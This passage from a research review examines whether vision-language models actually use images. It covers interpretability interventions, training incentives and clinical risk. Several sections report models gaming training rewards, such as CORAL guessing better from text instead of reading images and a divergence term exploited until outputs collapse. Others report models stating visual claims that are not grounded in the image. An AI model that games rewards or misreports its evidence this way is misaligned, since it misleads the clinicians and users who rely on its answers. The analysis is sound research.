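Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-position patching, a standard method for text-only models, fails for vision-language models. But they may have patched too early. In the examples they show, they patched one or two layers before the average crossover, when little information about colour may have reached the last position. The same patch after the final layer would completely replace the model's next-token prediction.

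These experiments also explain successes better than failures. A change from "blue" to "yellow" shows what the model relied on when it answered "blue". To show that a model answered wrongly because it didn't use information it had, an experimenter would have to start with a model that calls the blue banana yellow and find an internal change that makes it answer "blue".

### Steering towards the image

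Steering comes closer to that test. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues subtracted the average activations for ordinary pictures from the average for altered ones, then added a multiple of the difference to every token at a chosen layer. In a second version, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They strengthened 50 features that were more active for altered pictures and weakened 50 that were more active for ordinary ones.

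The table gives accuracy on 293 held-out colour conflicts, at the best layer for each model.

| Model | No steering | Average difference | Sparse features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

The largest gain was 3.8 points, for InternVL2-8B, which corrected 14 answers and got 3 wrong that it had previously got right. The net gains in the table range from 4 to 11 answers. The researchers tried five layers and several strengths but don't describe a separate set of images for choosing the best, so some of the gain may be luck.

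InternVL2-8B made about 48 errors without steering, and the best setting corrected fewer than a third of them. The corrections show that the model could produce those answers without a better image. But the steering direction may push the model towards unusual colours instead of making it follow the picture. Testing the same steering on pictures of ordinary yellow bananas would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that followed the picture would still answer "yellow". The study reports steering results only for altered pictures.

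### Blocking the path from image to text

Attention knockout stops chosen words from drawing on the visual tokens, so it can show which part of a prompt the visual information passes through. Testa and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had to choose between two Italian descriptions of a short video. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. The description to which a model gave the higher probability counted as its choice.

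The table shows how many choices changed when the researchers cut off each part of the text from the video. The spatial items are about where things are, and the causal items are about why something happened.

| Text cut off from the video | Qwen, spatial | LLaVA, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | 8.2% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Option A | 17.6% | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.1% |
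| Option B | 15.0% | 16.5% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Whole prompt | 26.4% | 23.8% | 21.6% | 20.1% |
| Response | 8.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Visual information entered mainly at the answer options. Cutting off the instruction changed up to 8% of choices but lowered accuracy by less than one point, so changes of that size may mostly reflect disruption.

On spatial items, the video raised Qwen's accuracy from 54% to 67%, and cutting off the whole prompt lowered it by 11.75 points, nearly all of the gain. In all four columns, this intervention removed roughly 80% to 90% of the video's benefit. Cutting off the response changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The models apparently built the visual evidence into their representation of the options, and the response drew on that representation.

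This route probably depends on the format. The instruction was only "Choose the correct description", so only the options contained anything to compare with the video. With a prompt like "Is there fluid around the lung?", the relevant words are in the question, so the visual information might enter there instead.

A third set of items, about the order of events, shows how the text prior can distort such measurements. The models chose the right description 43% and 44% of the time when scored by the probability of the full sentence, but 77% and 73% when they answered with a letter. For items containing "while", sentence-based accuracy was 13% and 17% with the video, and 12% and 25% without it. The wording apparently affected the probabilities so strongly that the video made little difference.

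### Are there two kinds of mirage?

*Mirage Probes* proposes that a model answering without an image can be in either of two separate states: textual biases, where it relies on the question alone, or spurious images, where it forms something like an internal image and answers from that. The evidence comes from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers labelled a response to a real image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. They dropped all other responses. The labels are only a proxy, because a response based on a correct reading of an X-ray is still labelled mirage-like if the model would have guessed the same answer without it.

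A probe trained on such labels could succeed by detecting the topic of the question. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question. When the paraphrases led to both kinds of response about the same image, the researchers kept one response of each kind as a pair. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses, to test how well the labels could be predicted without activations. The table compares this classifier with the probes, which used activations from the main sequence of layers. Both were trained on the pairs, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

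| Model and input | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis, activations | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Ovis, words | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, activations | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen, words | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% | 52.2% |

The activations seem to contain some information about the label that the words do not, especially on VQA-RAD, but the signal is modest. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the word classifier beat one of the probes (66.7% to 63.3%), although the paper says the probes always did better. That comparison had only 18 paired samples. With unpaired training examples, the word classifier also beat the linear probe for Qwen (72.8% to 59.0%).

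Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, was up to 98% accurate. But the labels also come from comparing those two conditions, so this probe may largely detect whether the model declined to answer when the image was missing.

The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder, and could hardly have found one with paired training. Both members of a pair have the same image, and the encoder processes it without the question, so its output is identical for both.

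The argument for two states begins with the better results on VQA-RAD. The researchers suggest that mirages there mostly involve spurious images, while those on the other benchmarks are a mixture that a single probe separates less well. To support this, they introduce the Prior Harnessing Index, which measures how much the text of a question helps a model find the correct answer:

index = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

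If the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 30%, the index is ln 3, or about 1.10. Ovis, the only model reported, averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The VQA-RAD question text therefore made the correct answer less likely on average, and within that benchmark mirage labels tended to go with low index values (correlation −0.36). On this account, a model has to invent an image when the text doesn't help it.

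The difference in averages may have a simpler explanation. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice benchmarks, so their questions list the allowed answers. That alone can make the correct answer much more probable than it is after "What is the answer?". VQA-RAD has free-form and yes/no questions.

The paper's other evidence is no more decisive. GPT-5-mini classified the question as needing the image in 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD and 99% of the non-mirage-like ones. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers trained separate probes for questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not. Accuracy did not improve, as it should have if the two kinds of question produced different kinds of mirage.

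Answers alone can't settle the matter. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* models a mirage as an average over the images that the question makes likely:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

A model that imagined X-rays in realistic proportions would, averaged over those images, give the same answer probabilities as one that had only learned how often each answer is correct. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of the imagined content itself. For example, a probe trained to detect fluid in real X-rays could be applied to the model's activations when there is no X-ray. *Mirage Probes* includes no such test and no intervention, and it presents the two states as a hypothesis.

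### A confidence score trained on black images

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, used a similar contrast for a more practical purpose, predicting whether an answer will be correct. They recorded a model's final-layer activation at the last position of the prompt, once with the real image and once with a black one. A small network, the probe, then learned to turn the real-image activation into a confidence score. Besides rewarding accurate confidence, the training added a penalty for each question that the model had answered correctly:

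penalty = max(0, margin − (confidence with real image − confidence with black image))

With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give a penalty of 0.1, while scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give none. Training requires the black image, but afterwards the probe computes a score from the real image alone, before the model has written anything.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset of everyday photographs and tested it on 30,514 questions from that dataset and six other sources, with five open models. Its average AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a similar probe trained without the black images. The improvement in AUC ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma-3-27B to about 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also fell, from 9.3 to 7.1 points.

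The probe's training doesn't require it to separate grounded answers from guesses, although the title suggests that it does. The penalty applies to every correct answer, including lucky guesses, and the probe could reduce it just by recognising a black picture. There is some evidence that the method helps with answers that don't depend on the image. For answers that stayed the same when the image changed, its confidence was significantly more accurate in 31 of 35 comparisons with other methods. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the difference between the two activations as a proxy, necessary but not sufficient for grounding. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model used the right part of the image, though a low one is a reason to check the answer.

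### How far the causal evidence goes

The interventions inside models support three causal conclusions, each for a particular set of open models.

| Intervention | Models | Supported conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Nine models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | When a model reports an altered colour, its answer depends on activations at the image positions |
| Steering | Three models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Changing activations can correct a few wrong colour answers without changing the image |
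| Attention knockout | Two models, 7 billion parameters each | In choices between descriptions, video evidence takes effect mainly through the text of the options |

None of these shows that most errors come from unused information. For colour, the evidence is that probe results and distances look similar for successes and failures, plus the few answers that steering corrected. To establish that a model fails to use information from a chest X-ray, researchers would need a probe that detects fluid in films where the model misses it, and would need to correct the answer by changing the activations the probe reads.

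The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Researchers have probed newer systems such as Qwen3-VL-32B, but the interventions in the table used older ones, with Qwen2.5-VL among the most recent. All these methods require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot apply them to closed commercial systems.

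## How training favours opportunistic use, and attempts to change it

Unlike steering, training sets a model's weights, so it may explain why a model uses the image for some questions but not others. The usual training methods reward a correct answer however the model reached it, and for many questions the text prior alone gives the correct answer.

### Where the learning signal comes from

When developers train a model on example answers, they usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, the push that training exerts on the log-odds of the right answer equals the remaining error:

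push = 1 − p

In the equation used earlier (log-odds = text prior + w × visual evidence), the push on w is the remaining error multiplied by the visual evidence. Suppose a model does not yet use the X-ray. The remaining error is 0.05 if its text prior gives the right answer a 95% probability, and 0.5 if the prior gives it 50%. Training on the same X-ray therefore pushes w ten times as hard when the prior is at 50%.

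If a 95% prior is wrong for one patient in 20, the push is 0.95 for that patient and averages 0.095 over all 20, with half of the total coming from that one patient. The average is about a fifth of the push at a 50% prior.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at each question and compares each with the rest of its group:

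advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the question gives no signal about which answers to prefer. *Same Reward, Different Skills* gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a single attempt is right. The table compares the two training methods, with groups of five.

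| Probability of the right answer | Push under cross-entropy | Chance of a mixed group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.95 | 22.6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 93.8% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 67.2% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 22.6% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.9% |

The methods differ most in the top row. Cross-entropy corrects the model most strongly when it is confidently wrong, but GRPO then rarely has a right answer to reward. For example, if the model almost always answered "red" for a blue strawberry, GRPO would get little signal from that image.

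On this account, models learn to use images mainly where the text prior is weak or, under cross-entropy, wrong. This could produce opportunistic use, but the explanation still needs to be tested. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model combines its prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule, with w near 1, and small updates in that direction add up over many examples. The explanation therefore predicts that models will learn to use images slowly or incompletely, and even this prediction could fail if skills learned on questions with weak priors carry over to other questions.

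### Competition between inputs

Research on networks that learn from two kinds of input at once offers some support for this. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes that such a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from faster. *Modality Competition* (2022) outlines a proof that this can begin by chance. Random starting values make some units match one input slightly better than the other, and training strengthens the match until those units stop responding to the other input.

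A vision-language model is usually built from a language model that has already been trained on text. This could make the imbalance worse, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

*MOSAIC* (2026) lists several remedies from this literature, such as weakening the updates for the dominant input or randomly withholding an input during training. Researchers have tested them mostly on classification tasks with sound and video. They may not transfer well to vision-language models, since a model can't practise answering a question the trainer has withheld. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work in which an early phase of learning from one input leaves a bias that rebalancing the updates can't fully correct.

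### Learning from grey pictures

*Same Reward, Different Skills* tests whether models need images to improve on questions that include them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with GRPO, varying only what accompanied each question. Before this training, the model scored 17.5% with images and 6.8% without them.

| Supplied during training | Gain when tested with images | Gain when tested without |
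| --- | --- | --- |
| Real image | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Grey picture | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |

Training on grey pictures produced about half the improvement that training on real images did, and 78% of it in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. But the improvement almost disappeared when the test had no images. The models had apparently become better at using details they could already extract, for example by reasoning more reliably. More readable answers can't fully explain the improvement, because grey pictures produced about the same share of it on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) also reports only a small loss of accuracy when black or white pictures randomly replaced training images.

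These results show that a model can earn more reward without learning anything new from images, but they don't establish the more specific claim that the strength of the prior on each question controls how much the model learns from its image.

Longer training on real images even made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at reading the coordinates of a named point. After 400 steps, with the vision encoder also trained, two runs scored 43.6% and 45.3% on the geometry problems. But on pairs of plots with different correct answers, they got both right 40.7% and 41.3% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the original model. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) studies similar changes in video models and attributes both the changes and their reversal to the strength of the reward.

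### More accurate answers that change less often

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. One was the original model. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images from PMC-VQA, one of the four benchmarks. Each model answered every question with the real image, with a blank grey one and with a "shuffled" one, which the paper describes as another image from the same benchmark.

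The study uses three measures of image use:

- The visual reliance score is accuracy with real images minus accuracy with shuffled ones.
- Image sensitivity is the share of answers that differ between the real and the shuffled image.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses that make a visual claim not found in the question, such as "the margin is irregular", while the answer stays the same with the shuffled image.

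| | Original | Trained on text | Trained with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, real images | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Responses with a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training raises accuracy while weakening visual grounding. The accuracy gain is about nine questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. The fall in sensitivity is larger, at about 34 questions. But sensitivity did not fall in the model trained on text alone, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always lower it.

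The fall also includes changes that have little to do with using an image well. An answer can change from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. The paper reports the first two rates, and subtraction gives the third.

| Change when the image is shuffled | Original | Trained with images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to wrong | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Wrong to right | 14.0% | 13.3% |
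| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 7.4% | 3.3% |

About half of the 8.4-point fall comes from the last row, where the trained model may just have switched less often between wrong answers. The share of answers that were right only with the real image fell by 3.6 points.

The results on PMC-VQA fit the training explanation best. After training on its questions, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with real images and from 29% to 48% with blank ones. The model became much better at guessing without the image, and a stronger text prior can lower sensitivity even if the weight on the image doesn't fall.

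The pattern was different on VQA-RAD, where sensitivity fell from 43% to 29% but the visual reliance score rose from 9 to 17 points, meaning that fewer answers changed but the real image helped more. The question is identical with both images, so text alone can't produce a difference between them. Better text shortcuts, which Zafar and colleagues suggest the model had learned, therefore don't explain the higher score. The study's most striking figure, a visual reliance score of −9 points for the text-trained model on PathVQA, has a 95% interval from −21 to 5, so it is compatible with no effect.

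A summary of the study, Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, describes hallucinated visual reasoning as cases where the answer would be the same whatever the image. But the test compares only two images. If both show a normal liver, a model can describe each accurately, answer "normal" twice and still count as hallucinating. The measure detects when a model uses visual language but its answer doesn't change between images. It does not test whether a particular claim affected the answer.

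### Questions that need the image

One remedy is to train on questions that a model can't answer from the text alone. Singla and colleagues did this with GRPO on Qwen3.5-4B, using questions they had generated for their benchmark. The reward was 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the right format. They trained a separate small set of added weights for each of the four kinds of question and left the vision encoder unchanged.

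Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 27 points. On questions written from the image alone, it rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, so the benefit extended beyond the training format.

Singla and colleagues interpret this as less reliance on text priors, but they report the test without images only for models that had not had this training. The gain could include better reasoning or formatting, since it did not depend on images in much of the geometry experiment. The set made by rewriting existing questions also transferred best, ahead of the questions written from the image alone. Repeating the training with grey pictures would show how much of the gain came from images.

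*Same Reward, Different Skills* includes that control for a set of artificial plots. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming the point. The same question appears with different plots, so its wording gives no clue to the answer. Without the image, the original 7-billion-parameter model was right only 0.3% of the time. Only some changes to a plot alter the correct answer.

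Accuracy on plots more crowded than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps of GRPO. At step 30 it had reached 74.0%, while training on grey pictures had produced essentially none of the gain. In another run, adding a caption that answered the training question, with the same images and reward, cut the gain by nearly two thirds. This is the most direct support for the training explanation, because only the need to use the images had changed.

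The experiment also shows that a model can still learn from a weak signal. The average training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on new plots kept rising until step 75. If the format was always right, a reward of 0.97 means 94% of answers were correct. At that success rate on every question, about a quarter of the groups would still contain both correct and incorrect answers.

For these plots, the trained model comes close to primary use, since its answers usually follow the relevant content and its accuracy falls to zero without it. But the plots involve no text prior that the model must override, so a model could learn to find the lowest point on a plot and still call a blue strawberry red.

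### Rewarding a difference between images

Another approach adds a term to the training objective that rewards dependence on the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, hid a large part of each image, typically 60% of its patches chosen at random, and compared the probability of the model's response with and without the mask:

ratio = P(response | question, intact image) / P(response | question, masked image)

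If a response has probability 0.8 with the intact image and 0.2 when some patches are masked, the ratio of the two is 4. If masking lowers the probability only to 0.78, the ratio is about 1.03. The method adds a divergence based on this ratio to the GRPO objective, so training favours responses that are correct and also depend on the masked patches.

The average score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 47.9% with ordinary GRPO to 49.9%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. The gains were larger on benchmarks that Wang and colleagues judged to depend more on vision, although three quarters of the larger model's gain on these benchmarks came from a counting task. When they sorted errors by hand, they found 30.5% fewer mistakes in reading the image.

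A model can increase the divergence without using the image well, for instance by making its response to the masked image less probable. At twice the divergence term's best weight, the smaller model's average fell to 34.4%. In a collapsed run of the larger model, responses filled with unrelated words. A penalty on the randomness of the outputs prevented collapse at moderate weights. Masking the whole image worked less well than masking part of it. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that it encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content.

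The method seems to do more than make models indiscriminately sensitive to images, since the trained models did about as well as the ordinary ones or better on text-only questions accompanied by pictures of random noise. But random patches may not contain the evidence needed to answer a question, and the results include no tests with conflict images or with images swapped for ones that reverse the correct answer. The results are evidence that the trained models use images better on tasks that need them, but they don't establish primary use.

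*Beyond Where to Look* (2026) raises the further problem that rewarding accurate perception doesn't force the model to use what it perceived when it reasons later. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by crediting words that describe the image based on how much they depend on the image, and words in the reasoning based on how much they depend on that description.

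Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, reward a changed answer more directly. Their model, CORAL, earns 1 for a correct answer and another 0.5 if its answer changes when a similar image with a different label replaces the original, even if the new answer is wrong. The second image's label may belong to a different question about that image, and the similarity of some pairs rounds to 1.00, so the correct answer might sometimes be the same for both images.

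CORAL's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3% on the same kind of 400-question test. But its answers stayed the same under shuffling 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model, even though training had rewarded it for changing them. Its accuracy without any image rose from 34.5% to 50.8%, so much of what it learned may have been how to guess better. The training and test benchmarks also overlap. These results don't show that the image became primary, or even that answers became more sensitive to it.

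The follow-up also makes the earlier study harder to interpret. It reports the same shuffled-image results, apart from rounding, for the three models both studies tested, but describes shuffling as scrambling patches of the original image. If so, a model's answer may have stayed the same because the model could still recognise enough in the patches.

### Paying for a useful look

Some models can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward the model for doing this only if it needed the crop and used it. For each crop, they compare the probability of the right answer when the model answers immediately, when it receives the real crop, and when it receives random patches of the same size from the same image.

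value of looking = P(real crop) − P(answer at once)

value of the evidence = P(real crop) − average P(random patches)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 with the real crop, 0.85 with random patches and 0.5 when the model answers without looking. Looking raised the probability by 0.4, but the real crop raised it only 0.05 more than random patches did, so most of the benefit came from something other than the evidence. The method uses the smaller of these two gains. If that gain exceeds a threshold and the final answer is correct, the look receives a bonus. Every other look receives a penalty of 0.05.

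The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that started from the same weights. A look is "spurious" if it fails at least one of the two tests. Spurious looks are measured on V*, a visual search benchmark.

| Reward | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Looks per question | Spurious looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Also looks that added evidence | 69.4% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
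| Also looks that beat answering at once | 71.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Also looks that passed both tests | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The last column partly repeats the training objective, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. In a more independent check, the models were stopped at their first crop and asked for an answer. For the model trained with the full reward, accuracy with the real crop was 6.8 points higher than when answering at once and 11.0 points higher than with a random patch. For the model rewarded only for correct answers, it was 1.1 points lower than when answering at once and 1.7 points higher than with a random patch.

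This is better evidence that the model relies on relevant content than a test that masks patches at random, because the random crops come from the same image. But the model already has the whole image before it crops, so the reward applies only to the extra crop. Nearly a third of crops on V* still fail a test.

The reward rule also favours selective looking. If the model already assigns the right answer a probability of 95%, another look can raise that probability by at most 0.05. This remaining error also limits learning under cross-entropy. Looks earn the most reward when the model is unsure or wrong. During training, the known answer shows when a confident model is wrong, but in use the model has to decide whether to look again without that information. If it learns to skip the extra look whenever it is confident, it will save computation on ordinary pictures but miss the detail in a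 conflict image.

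## Why occasional image use carries different risks from ignoring images

A model that looks closely only when it is unsure will handle most pictures well. Whether that makes it safer than a model that never uses the picture depends on how people test it and what they do with its answers. The argument that occasional use is a separate kind of risk has four premises:

1. A few image swaps expose a model that ignores images, while a model that uses them occasionally passes tests that report averages.
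2. Its visible successes lead people to trust it in cases where it is guessing.
3. Its errors gather where the image contradicts the text prior, which includes rare and atypical cases.
4. Neither its confidence nor its stated reasoning reliably marks those cases.

### A thousand scans

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a finding (all figures in this example are invented). One model always answers "no". Another reads a random half of the scans, classifies 95% of those correctly whether or not they show the finding, and answers "no" for the rest. A third reads every scan and classifies 95% of them correctly.

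| Model | Accuracy | Findings missed | False alarms | "Yes" answers that are right | "No" answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "no" | 90% | 100 | 0 | None given | 10% |
| Reads a random half | 92.5% | 52.5 | 22.5 | 67.9% | 5.6% |
| Reads every scan | 95% | 5 | 45 | 67.9% | 0.6% |

The occasional reader reads 50 of the scans with the finding and misses the finding in 2.5 of them on average. It also misses the finding in all 50 that it doesn't read. Its accuracy is only 2.5 points below the full reader's, but it misses more than ten times as many findings.

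Both readers say "yes" only after reading a scan, so their "yes" answers are equally reliable. Their "no" answers differ in reliability, but a clinic has less reason to check those. A clinic that followed up only "yes" answers would miss the difference.

A real model is unlikely to pick scans at random. Suppose half of the findings are obvious and half are subtle. A model that detects 95% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, with the same 22.5 false alarms, has exactly the same totals as the random reader. But its swap premium (sensitivity plus specificity minus 100) depends on which findings the tester chooses.

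| Model | Premium, obvious findings | Premium, subtle findings | Premium, equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads a random half | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Detects only obvious findings | 92.5 | −2.5 | 45 |
| Reads every scan | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The selective model does slightly better than the full reader on obvious findings because it raises fewer false alarms, so it would pass a check that used only textbook examples.

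Repeating the query reduces missed findings for the random reader but not for the selective one. If the random reader chose a new half each time, three independent runs would all miss a given finding about 14% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a single run. The selective reader would miss the same 50 patients every time.

### What a swap test can find

Ten pairs of scans, with the finding present in only one scan of each pair, are enough to identify the model that always says "no", because its answers never differ within a pair. The random reader's answers differ in about 48% of pairs, so there is a 99.8% chance that they differ in at least one pair out of ten. It would therefore almost certainly pass a test that checks only whether the image ever affects the answer. If the tester instead counts the pairs with different answers, the expected count is about five for the random reader and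 nine for the full reader. The selective model's count would also be about nine if all the findings were obvious.

The first premise is therefore too strong. Swaps can expose occasional use if they include difficult cases and the tester compares the result with a competent reader's rather than with zero.

The chest X-ray audit illustrates both points. Swapping the films immediately exposed LLaVA-Med-7B's failure to use them. Lotfinia and colleagues passed systems whose premium was reliably above zero. Four systems met this rule with premiums well below the radiologists', and three of them hardly responded to a partly collapsed lung. Accuracy on the swapped films would have been a poor guide to image use. After the opposite-label swap, the four image users answered 59.9% to 68.7% of the questions about findings correctly for the new film, compared with 59.6% for Mistral-Small-4-119B, whose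 answers did not follow the finding. Given the make-up of the question set, always answering "no" would have scored 59.5%.

### Do successes invite trust?

Several experiments show that wrong advice from an AI system makes clinicians less accurate, though the size of the effect varies enormously. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

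This resembles the second premise, in which early successes come before errors. But the experiment had no group without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much of the deference those suggestions caused. The system was also simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the later cases.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting radiographs, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the model's error and lost accuracy, which was the trial's strict definition of harm. Harm therefore occurred in 0.2% of all AI-assisted observations,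 but in 10% of those where the model was wrong.

Clinicians may also defer to advice that conflicts with what they see. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast images, when residents classified an image correctly but the AI estimate was wrong, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

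There is less evidence that one success increases trust in the next answer. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, found that trust in one recommendation was associated with trust in the next, but this may only mean that some people trust AI more than others. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. An experiment described in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions, and the order did not affect whether they accepted later ones.

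Some evidence also supports the contrast with a model that fails visibly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites work in which trust fell sharply after people saw a system make errors, even when its performance stayed within the expected range. The review also found over-reliance or related biases in ten studies. People can therefore trust a system too much until they notice its errors, then trust it too little.

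### Advice that comes with evidence

A model that occasionally uses images may describe a blurred lung margin along with its answer, and that description could make a guess look as if it came from the image. The closest experiment used written sources instead of images. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with citations. The physicians judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer and could revise their own answers.

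Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system helped overall. The harm was in the cases where a physician had started with the right answer and the system was wrong:

| Physician's judgment of the citations | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supported the wrong answer | 23 | 34.8% |
| None supported it | 25 | 92.0% |

The difference is large, but it is based on 48 cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random. Harder questions may have led to both more convincing citations and less certainty among physicians. The physicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, a step that ordinary software may not require.

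Showing people where a model looked may not solve the problem. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomized study that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Wrong advice can clearly mislead clinicians, and evidence that seems to support it probably makes this worse. Occasional image use may produce more misplaced trust than ignoring images does, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of model.

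### Where the errors fall

In the thousand-scan example, the random reader is wrong on 52.5% of scans with the finding and 2.5% of those without it. Most of its errors therefore fall on the tenth of patients who have the finding, because its usual answer is "no". Errors are even more concentrated for the model that always says "no", which is wrong on all of those patients and none of the others. This concentration makes occasional image use dangerous, but doesn't distinguish it from ignoring images.

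Rarity can produce the same pattern even if the model gives every image the same weight. In the earlier example, an image favours one answer by 100 to 1 but counts as only 10 to 1 at half weight. Suppose the model's text prior matches how common each finding is.

| Share of patients with the finding | Probability at full weight | Probability at half weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 91.7% | 52.6% |
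| 5% | 84.0% | 34.5% |
| 2% | 67.1% | 16.9% |

The half-weight model reports the most common of the three findings and misses the other two, although the images are equally clear for all three. Someone who tested it only on the most common finding would conclude that it reads images.

In the experiments with conflict images, models often gave the familiar answer when a clear picture contradicted it, which supports the general mechanism. Applying this to rare diseases is an inference from those experiments and from the arithmetic. An atypical case of a common disease is different, because the prior may favour the right answer while the visual cue is hard to recognise. The relevant prior is the model's own, and it can favour disease as well as health. Most of the diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro invented for missing scans were diseases, so a model that uses images only occasionally could also raise false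 alarms that a normal film should have prevented.

How often answers with low sensitivity to the image are confidently wrong also depends on the questions. In Zhang's blur experiments, typically 25% to 30% of the least sensitive fifth of answers on HallusionBench were wrong and given with above-median confidence. The share was smaller on MMVP and smallest on POPE.

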